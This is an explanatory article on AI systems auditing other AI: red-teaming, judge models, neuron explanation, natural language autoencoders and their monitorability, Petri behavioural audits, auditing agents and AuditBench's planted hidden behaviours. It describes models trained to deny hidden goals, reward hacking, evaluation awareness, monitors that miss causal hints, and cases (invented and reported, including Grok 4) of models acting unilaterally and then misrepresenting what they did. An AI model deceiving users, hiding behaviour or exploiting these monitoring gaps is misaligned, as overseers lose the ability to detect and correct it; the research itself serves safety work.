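# Using AI systems to assist safety research and auditing, and the risk of self-auditing

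## What does it mean for AI to help audit AI?

Companies that build AI systems test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release and continue to monitor them afterwards. A few years ago, people did nearly all of this work by hand. AI systems now do much of it. They write test scenarios, hold the test conversations, grade the results, examine the internal workings of other systems and sometimes propose fixes. This lets researchers check far more behaviour than they could read through themselves. But the checking system often comes from the same developer as the system it checks and is closely related to it. The worry is that it will therefore miss or excuse the other system's faults.

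The systems in question are *language models*, programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. This skill is so general that nobody can tell in advance what a particular model can do or will produce, as *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) points out, so developers have to find out by testing.

After this first training, a model only continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second phase, *post-training*, where they show it examples of good answers and reinforce the responses that people or other models rate highly. *Alignment* is how closely the resulting model's behavior matches what its developers and users want. An *agent* is a model that a developer has connected to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

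### Three kinds of work

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. A model's internal activity consists of very long lists of numbers, and researchers try to work out which patterns in them represent which ideas. Other models can help by inspecting and describing the patterns. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe an agent that used interpretability tools on another model and formed the odd hypothesis that it recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

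*Red-teaming* means searching, as an attacker would, for inputs or situations that make a model misbehave. *Evaluation* means measuring how often, or how badly, a model shows some behaviour under set conditions. A red-teamer needs only one bad conversation to show that a model can misbehave, but estimating how often it does so takes many more.

In practice the three overlap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, one model used interpretability tools to examine the record of each simulated conversation. Another model then scored what the tools had found, such as whether Mythos 5.2 was internally treating the situation as a test.

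### From a hunch to a system card

Suppose a researcher is testing a new model a few weeks before its release. She gives it a business plan with an obvious flaw, and it calls the plan exceptional. When she wrongly corrects one of the model's sums, it thanks her and abandons the right answer. She suspects that it flatters its users, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. Turning that suspicion into a published finding takes seven steps, and a model can now do several of them alone.

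1. *The hunch (usually a person).* She has an impression and no measurement. Such impressions can be worth more than they look. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be badly sycophantic. The company's automated tests had generally looked good, while some expert testers had reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted OpenAI's account, thought its biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers.

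2. *The scenarios (a person or a model).* The researcher thinks up situations in which flattery would show: a proud first novelist, a patient with a bad theory about his own illness. She can write a few lines on each, or hand over the writing too. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates a set of tests from a description of the behaviour. For its own broadest audit the company still relies on a list of about 2,100 scenarios that its staff wrote largely by hand.

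3. *The conversations (a model).* The model under suspicion is now the *target model*. An *investigator model* plays the novelist, sends a dreadful first chapter and fishes for praise. If the target holds firm, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another approach. It can also invent documents, tools and the results those tools return. When Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for audits of this kind, in October 2025, it counted the building of such props among the manual jobs that the tool takes over.

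4. *The scores (a model).* A *judge model* reads each *transcript*, the full written record of a conversation, and scores it for flattery. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over long conversations, agreement between the judge model and human labels came to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between one person and another was only 0.60. On conversations that the researchers had held back, the judge's figure fell to 0.63. The judge did well by that standard, but the standard is a loose one, since people themselves disagree a good deal about what counts as flattery.

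5. *The reading (a person, after a model has sorted the pile).* A human reviewer takes the worst transcripts. According to *Section 4b* of an outside summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a model went through 1,000 transcripts looking for deliberate underperformance and passed 20 to people. The reviewer then has to decide what a bad transcript means. Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. Perhaps the investigator begged for praise so shamelessly that no real user would resemble it.

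6. *The repair (a model can propose and test one).* Where to intervene is not obvious. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so post-training is the natural suspect, yet *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found the fault already present before post-training in most of the model lines it measured, with later training pushing it up or down. Automated alignment researchers, agents that run such training experiments with little human direction, have already produced fixes for sycophancy, as Anthropic reports.

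7. *The published line (a person, with a model checking the draft).* The finding ends up in a *system card*, the report a developer issues on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

A line like that can tell a reader less than it seems to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. It also explains that its audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the mix of scenarios. The scores therefore show that the new model flatters less than earlier ones did in the same tests, but not how often it will flatter a customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more broadly that the absence of observed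 failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Models can also help with drafting. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final version of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked it to look for misrepresentations and omissions. Mythos 5 wrote a favourable review with some reservations about what the draft left out, and Anthropic published the review with a reply. The researcher in the invented case could get the same help, but she would still be responsible for the sentence she publishes.

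### Why developers automate

AI audits now produce more material than anyone could read. For the September 2026 audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions, each of which could contain dozens of separate conversations, and had a judge model score the sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour. That produced over a hundred thousand scores for one model. Across the whole alignment assessment, the company's experts read hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands. The audits are also growing. An outside summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, gives a figure of 2,300 sessions for the equivalent exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks.

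Anthropic notes that tests built by hand take a lot of researcher time and can become invalid when their questions leak into training data or when models outgrow them. It says that with Petri, a researcher can test a hypothesis with minutes of hands-on effort. Anthropic also argues that as AI begins to build itself, safety research will keep pace only if it is automated too. That argument depends on the automated work being good, and the amount of work produced is a poor measure of its quality.

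In one of the earliest experiments, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) used a model to generate half a million questions by having it continue a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone". The researchers put the questions to a chatbot, and a smaller model that they had trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. They then trained the attacking model further, rewarding it whenever a question drew an offensive reply. More than 40% of its questions now succeeded, but they had become repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Human attackers worked on a smaller scale. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released a collection of 38,961 human attacks that September. By the end of the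 year, Perez and another group of colleagues had moved on from attacks to evaluations, using models to write whole sets of test questions, including some about sycophancy.

### How close is the checker?

The attacker, the chatbot and the classifier in the February experiment all came from DeepMind's Gopher models. They belonged to one *model family*, a group of models from a single developer that share architecture, training data, training methods or ancestry. Model-written red-teaming therefore began as *self-auditing*, which means checking a model with itself, a copy, or a member of its own family. Perez and colleagues noted from the start that biases models absorb from their training data limit both the attacker and the classifier.

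Self-auditing is a matter of degree. The table runs from the closest relation to the most distant, which lies outside self-auditing altogether.

| Checker | What it shares with the target | In the flattery case |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, same conversation | Everything, including its own earlier words | The model praises the novel, and the user asks whether it meant that |
| A fresh copy | The same *weights* (the numbers learned in training), but no memory of the conversation | A new session reads the transcript cold |
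| An earlier version | Much of the training data and method | Last spring's release scores this autumn's |
| A sibling | The developer, and often the same starting model, but a different course of post-training | The developer's cheaper model scores its flagship |
| A model from another developer | Public text and common techniques | A competitor's model scores the transcript |

Anthropic's September audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 used an earlier version, Claude Mythos 5, as both judge and investigator. A variant of Mythos 5 without safeguards also served as an investigator. A competitor's model would have been more independent of the target, but not completely, because developers train on much of the same public text and Anthropic lists data generated by other models among its training material.

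A model closely related to the one being audited can also be the more useful tool. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* tested which other model could best predict the questions on which a finished model, Tülu-3 70B, gave way most under pressure from a user. Of the questions picked out using the model's own preceding training stage, 90% were on the finished model's list, compared with 50% for a sibling model and about 20% expected from picking at random. An auditor with little time would do well to start with the earlier stage. This result shows that the earlier stage can help find likely weak spots, but not whether it would judge the answers fairly.

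A company assessing its own product raises a different, institutional problem. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, so it would have been assessing its own work even if people had read every transcript and no model had taken part. A government institute with no stake in the result still conducts a self-audit whenever it uses a Claude model to investigate a Claude model.

Petri's history shows that an auditing tool can move to a different organization while the model doing the auditing stays just as closely related to its target. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. The current version, *Inspect Petri*,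 is a joint project between Meridian Labs and the UK institute's red team. A Claude investigator is still as closely related to a Claude target as it was when Anthropic maintained the tool. Similarly, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer, are independent but may still rely on the developer's own models to do the reading.

Self-audits can fail through favouritism, shared blind spots or deliberate distortion. For example, a judge model might be checking a related model for flattery. A judge that shows favouritism scores the flattering replies higher than it would score the same replies from an unrelated model. If the two models share a blind spot, both have learned to treat flattery as ordinary politeness, so the judge fails to detect it. A judge that deliberately distorts the audit detects the flattery but reports none, because it has aims that an honest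 audit would obstruct.

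## How do language models help explain what happens inside other models?

A judge model that reads transcripts has only the target's written output to go on. If the target praised a badly written first chapter, the transcript does not show whether it had internally recognised the chapter as bad. This matters to an auditor because a model that cannot recognise bad writing needs a different fix from one that recognises it and praises it anyway. Interpretability researchers look for the answer in the model's internal activity, increasingly with the help of other language models.

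### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer. It has one activation per token, and it "fires" when that activation is high.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a layer's activations down into a few patterns, called *features*, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers still disagree about whether this extra step is necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Either way, someone has to work out what each neuron or feature responds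 to, and even an old model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated that job in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain, in three steps, the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller OpenAI model.

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives passages that make a neuron fire, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
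2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 then receives a passage and the description, without the real activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron would fire on each token if the description were right.
3. *Score.* A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means that one tends to rise where the other falls.

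Suppose GPT-2 reads "The storm soaked the town", and one neuron responds as in the second column below. The other columns show the predictions from three different descriptions of the neuron. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Real activation | "Bad weather" | "Words beginning with s" | "Places" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| storm | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
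| soaked | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| town | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score** | | **0.97** | **0.98** | **−0.30** |

The first score compares the real activations with the "bad weather" predictions. Both lists average 3. Subtracting 3 from every number, multiplying the two lists together token by token, and adding up the products gives 65. The squares of the adjusted numbers add up to 56 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions. Dividing 65 by the square root of 56 × 80 gives a score of 0.97.

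"Places" is clearly wrong. "Words beginning with s" scores slightly better than "bad weather", but five tokens are too few to show which of the two is right.

When OpenAI ran the loop on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, just over 1,000 got a description that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those people wrote. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its description, and when the explaining model was more capable, but they fell as the model under study got larger. To score higher on larger models, explaining models would therefore have to improve faster than the models under study became harder to explain.

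In this loop, GPT-4 checks GPT-4's own descriptions, but there is less room for bias towards its own output than with a judge model that assigns scores, because its predictions have to match real activations. A description could still score well and mislead a person if the explainer and the simulator both interpret a vague phrase in the same unusual way.

Later work mostly made this process less expensive and improved its results. In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trained a smaller open model to write neuron descriptions. The lab generated several candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations, the same test used in earlier work. It published descriptions for every neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

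### How a good description can be wrong

One way to test whether a neuron responds to bad weather or to words beginning with s is to try sentences on which the two descriptions disagree. If the neuron fires on "hail" in "Hail flattened the barley" but stays inactive throughout "Seven spoons sat still", the results fit the weather description and not the other. Passages where the neuron doesn't fire are as important as those where it does, because a description written only from passages that make it fire is likely to be too broad.

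*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions in this way. It treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on every text that refers to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores from GPT-4 had high error rates.

A description can also be right about when a neuron fires but leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The neuron would get the same description and score in either case.

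To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene by changing the neuron's activation while the model is running and checking whether the output changes as the description implies. If the weather neuron is part of how the model represents weather, switching it on during a story about a picnic should make the next sentence more likely to mention rain. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also ran intervention tests, and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts that GPT-4 had assigned to them. An auditor therefore could not have used those descriptions to explain why GPT-2 behaved as it did. Some of the descriptions could still be true, since a model may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one makes no visible difference.

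### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, an agent that Shaham and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, studies image models as a human researcher would, by forming a hypothesis, trying to disprove it and revising it. It is a general-purpose model that needs no special training, and it has tools to find images that make a neuron fire, generate new ones and edit them. If a neuron fires on photographs of men in ties, MAIA can remove the tie and check whether the neuron still fires. It then writes a description of what the neuron responds to. Its developers tested these descriptions by measuring how well they predicted the neuron's response to new images, and they also tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose true trigger they knew. MAIA did about as well as human experts, though it sometimes settled on an early hypothesis and looked mainly for evidence to support it.

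Shone and Dunlap judge descriptions of neurons by what people can do with them. A Claude agent, or a simple similarity search, picks out neurons that look relevant to a safety question, using the passages that make them fire, their automated descriptions, and the output of a *J-lens*, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as methods that need training. Leading to both a working detector and a working way to steer the model is a harder test of a description than correlation.

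Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it gets the relevant questions wrong. Using the same methods, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning techniques they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which an ordinary test of the model's answers could miss.

### Translating activations into sentences

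Methods that explain neurons one at a time still leave the auditor with thousands of short descriptions to combine. Newer methods feed a whole activation, the full list of numbers for one token at one layer, into a language model, which produces sentences about it.

An *activation oracle* is a version of the target model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on questions with known answers, for example about an instruction in the original prompt, and test it on further questions of that kind. However, a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simply rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction, and that the oracles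 sometimes invented answers with complete confidence.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method developed at Anthropic, uses two models to describe an activation without anyone having to ask questions about it. The *verbaliser* takes the activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If it succeeds, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

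The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target. A fresh copy produces gibberish when given an activation, so the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They then trained the two together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstructor could accurately rebuild the activation from its text.

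They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*. This is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. The score is 0 for guessing the mean and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

A text can score well without being true, so the researchers looked for other evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text and made matching changes to related words. They ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the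 steering was strong enough, it removed "rabbit" from the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

Another experiment largely answers the objection that inserting the idea of a mouse will make any model more likely to write "mouse". A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the NLA's text, replacing only "reward" with "penalty". The model gave odd numbers more often than it had before the edit, and more often than when the researchers changed its activations at random. The effect may be fragile, since the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

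NLAs have also helped researchers diagnose real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This prompted the researchers to search for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled fifty tokens from each transcript and flagged it if the NLA's explanation of any token mentioned a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

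The main weakness is *confabulation*, confident detail that is false. An NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because there was no text to compare with claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

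An NLA is also about as closely related to its target as a checker can be. This may be an advantage, because training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation fully, so it might reveal something the target would lie about if asked. But a verbaliser with the same background knowledge as its target can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models of this kind often report their own knowledge instead of the target's.

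### Can a monitor trust the translation?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested whether someone reading an NLA's text could tell a true account of the target from a false one. It begins with a proof that the reconstruction score cannot settle the question. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "copyright" for "trademark" and "trademark" for "copyright", and its reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the text would mislead human readers.

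Something similar happened in an experiment by Zhang and Turner that Denamganaï describes. An NLA that started its training on implausible explanations scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A judge model found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal one's.

Denamganaï's main experiment tested whether monitors could pick out a true account of a conversation from false versions of it. It used two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, each with a publicly released NLA, and just under a hundred real conversations for each. For every conversation, a model wrote short true accounts, such as that the user is asking about trademark compliance, and then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two details. Some monitors saw the NLA's text, some saw the activation and some saw the transcript.

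Carelessly written false versions can give the answer away, for instance if they all share an odd word. Denamganaï therefore reran each monitor with evidence from the wrong conversation to get a baseline, and counted only the improvement over it, as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For example, a monitor that scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563 closed 12% of the gap.

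That 12% was the actual result for a language model reading Qwen's NLA text. For Gemma the figure was about 25%. The monitor was a DeepSeek model, chosen from outside the family that wrote the accounts, and it closed between 92% and 100% of the gap when it read the transcript. The NLA text was much more useful for an easier task, identifying which of several conversations it came from. So it conveyed the general subject well but the details poorly, which fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found about themes.

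If a transcript is available, reading it is the better way to find out what a conversation was about. An NLA is useful only if it reveals something the transcript does not, and Denamganaï tested one such case. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also asked each question without the hint to determine whether the hint had caused the answer. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, could partly tell too, so the activations held at least some of this information. The probe scored 0.72 to 0.73 on Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 on Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. Monitors reading the NLA text closed at most 8% of the distance to a perfect score, and none of the more than 1,000 NLA explanations mentioned a hint.

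These results come from two small models with one NLA each, and the hint test read a single position in each prompt. A larger model's NLA, read at many positions, might do better. Still, whether a hint caused an answer is the kind of question an auditor would want to ask.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

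Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of their reasoning, auditors will depend more on tools that read activations.

Translating activations into text has proved easier than full explanation, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also take a lot of compute. An NLA writes around 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so it can cover only a sample of the activations in a long transcript. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence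 that nothing is wrong, since the NLAs in Denamganaï's study mentioned none of the hints.

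## How do AI agents red-team and evaluate other models?

Monitors that read activations supplement the older approach of putting a model in a situation and watching what it does. A behavioural audit does this on a large scale, with an investigator model playing everyone except the target and a judge model scoring the result. Petri is the easiest example to follow because its scenarios are public.

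### One audit, step by step

A Petri audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short, plain-English description of a scenario. An invented example reads: "The target handles invoices for a furniture importer. Let it find signs that the finance director is paying himself through a shell company, and see what it does."

The investigator has to simulate the rest of the importer. It writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user talks to it. It also writes the messages of an overworked bookkeeper and invents tools, such as one for searching invoices. No invoices exist, so when the target searches for them, the investigator returns made-up results.

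Anthropic also let the investigator *prefill* the target's reply, which means writing the first words and letting the target continue. If the target merely mentions the odd payments to the bookkeeper, the investigator can rewind the conversation, make the evidence more damning and try again, and the target won't remember the earlier attempt.

Suppose that in one version the target emails the police without telling anyone, then assures the bookkeeper that it has only sorted the invoices. The judge reads the transcript and scores it separately on several dimensions. This transcript would score high for unprompted initiative and for deceiving the user, and low for sycophancy.

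People then read the transcripts with the worst scores, often to find out what a score means. In the tests that accompanied Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. The researchers read its transcripts and found that, much like the model in the invented example, it repeatedly acted on its own initiative and misrepresented what it had done when someone asked.

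Anthropic suggests trying draft scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even an old model behaves perfectly, the temptation is probably too weak for the scenario to be useful.

### The audit Anthropic runs on its own models

Anthropic's internal audit has the same basic design as Petri but many more scenarios.

| | Petri 2.0 (January 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
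|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 181 | about 1,150 | about 2,100 |
| Sessions per target | 362 | about 2,300 | about 4,100 |
| Investigators | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself | Claude Mythos 5, with and without safeguards |

Two investigators work through each scenario, so there are about twice as many sessions as scenarios. Anthropic lists 41 measures for Mythos Preview. Most cover faults, such as helping with fraud or leaving out facts that a user would clearly want to know, and some cover good qualities, such as warmth. Four cover obstacles to the audit itself, such as private reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the target's answers.

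An investigator that has to invent every file makes mistakes that a capable target can spot. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore let the investigator connect the target to real, isolated computers, some of which held copies of the company's own code. Other tests continued real work sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had done something reckless. These tests are realistic, but Anthropic acknowledges that they are biased, because a new model that was equally reckless in different situations would look safer than it is. The company keeps most of its scenarios private because later models might learn about them in training and recognise the test.

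Anthropic had always used an earlier model as the investigator, partly so that no model would grade its own work too kindly. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at drawing out bad behaviour, so the company ran the audit once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The details of the findings differed, but the comparisons between models were consistent. No measure showed Mythos Preview to be significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better under the other.

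The more recent audits differ in both size and findings. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on this audit, and in September a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. The November audit of Mythos 5.2 added the review of internal activity described earlier.

A better average score does not necessarily mean less risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and rare misbehavior barely changes an average over thousands of sessions. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, yet judged the risk from misalignment to be higher than for previous models, though still "very low". By September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

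### Three auditing agents

Anthropic presented three AI agents in July 2025. One of them investigates a single model in depth, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data. In one investigation, it suspected the model of recommending too much bottled water.

Anthropic tested the agent on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal. The goal was a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend. Three of the four human teams that had already looked for the goal found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The agent succeeded in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches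 of the training data were key to success, and an outside auditor who can only chat with a model has neither.

Another agent builds evaluations. A researcher names a behaviour, and the agent designs a test for it, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. When Anthropic checked the finished tests, they distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it in 88% of runs. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

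The remaining agent, a red-teamer, holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without looking for any particular fault. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted, but this result is partly due to human work, because a person had to read the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. It has also been useful in a real audit, that of the Claude 4 models, where it found several of the behaviours that Anthropic later described in the system card.

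The investigator's figures may somewhat overstate its ability, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same model. The agents also failed in ways that a human auditor usually would not, such as losing track of their earlier findings during a long investigation.

### Why researchers plant faults

When an investigator reports nothing in an ordinary audit, researchers can't tell whether the model is sound or the investigator missed something. In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a fault and ask an auditor to find it, so they can count the misses. Agents are well suited to these games because, unlike a human team that has learned the answer, they can start over without knowing it as many times as the researchers like, with a different tool each time.

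AuditBench extends this from one model to 56, with four versions of each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another is to praise everything that Anthropic researchers show the model but treat everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them to deny the behaviour, using a more thorough method for some and a less thorough one for others.

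The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied fragments of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
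| A helper model that gets the target to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that steers the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Getting the target to write the user's lines works because it can reveal what the target saw in training. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. With this technique, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found the bias through chat alone.

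Most of the benefit came from the helper. When the investigator had to run the raw-text technique itself, it never used the technique in two thirds of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent that has it more successful.

The Petri result shows another way this can happen. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted fault. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, but few of AuditBench's faults do. The summaries did help with a model that sycophantically defers to users who are wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. But for a model that withholds information to protect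 animals, the number fell from 60 to 37.

Investigators also misunderstood good evidence. For example, one model becomes more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigators reported sycophancy.

Interpretability tools helped less in AuditBench than in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. On the easiest models to audit, which learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly to deny it, the tools raised investigators' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly to deny their behaviour, the tools lowered the rate by a few percentage points. AuditBench is probably stronger evidence because the earlier result came from a single target, although AuditBench's investigators could not search the training data. How the researchers trained the target mattered at least as much as the tools. Across all tools,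 investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The comparisons between tools will probably stay accurate for longer than the success rates. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the study came out, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that stronger investigators find considerably more.

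Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included sound models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing.

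### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely. The investigator in an auditing game also knows that there is one fault and that it can be described in a sentence, but a real auditor can't assume either.

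Some natural faults are easier to find than planted ones, though. AuditBench's models were specifically trained to deny their faults, whereas testers could sense GPT-4o's sycophancy in conversation. So no fixed adjustment can convert results from auditing games into predictions about real audits. Since nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles those of future models, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds.

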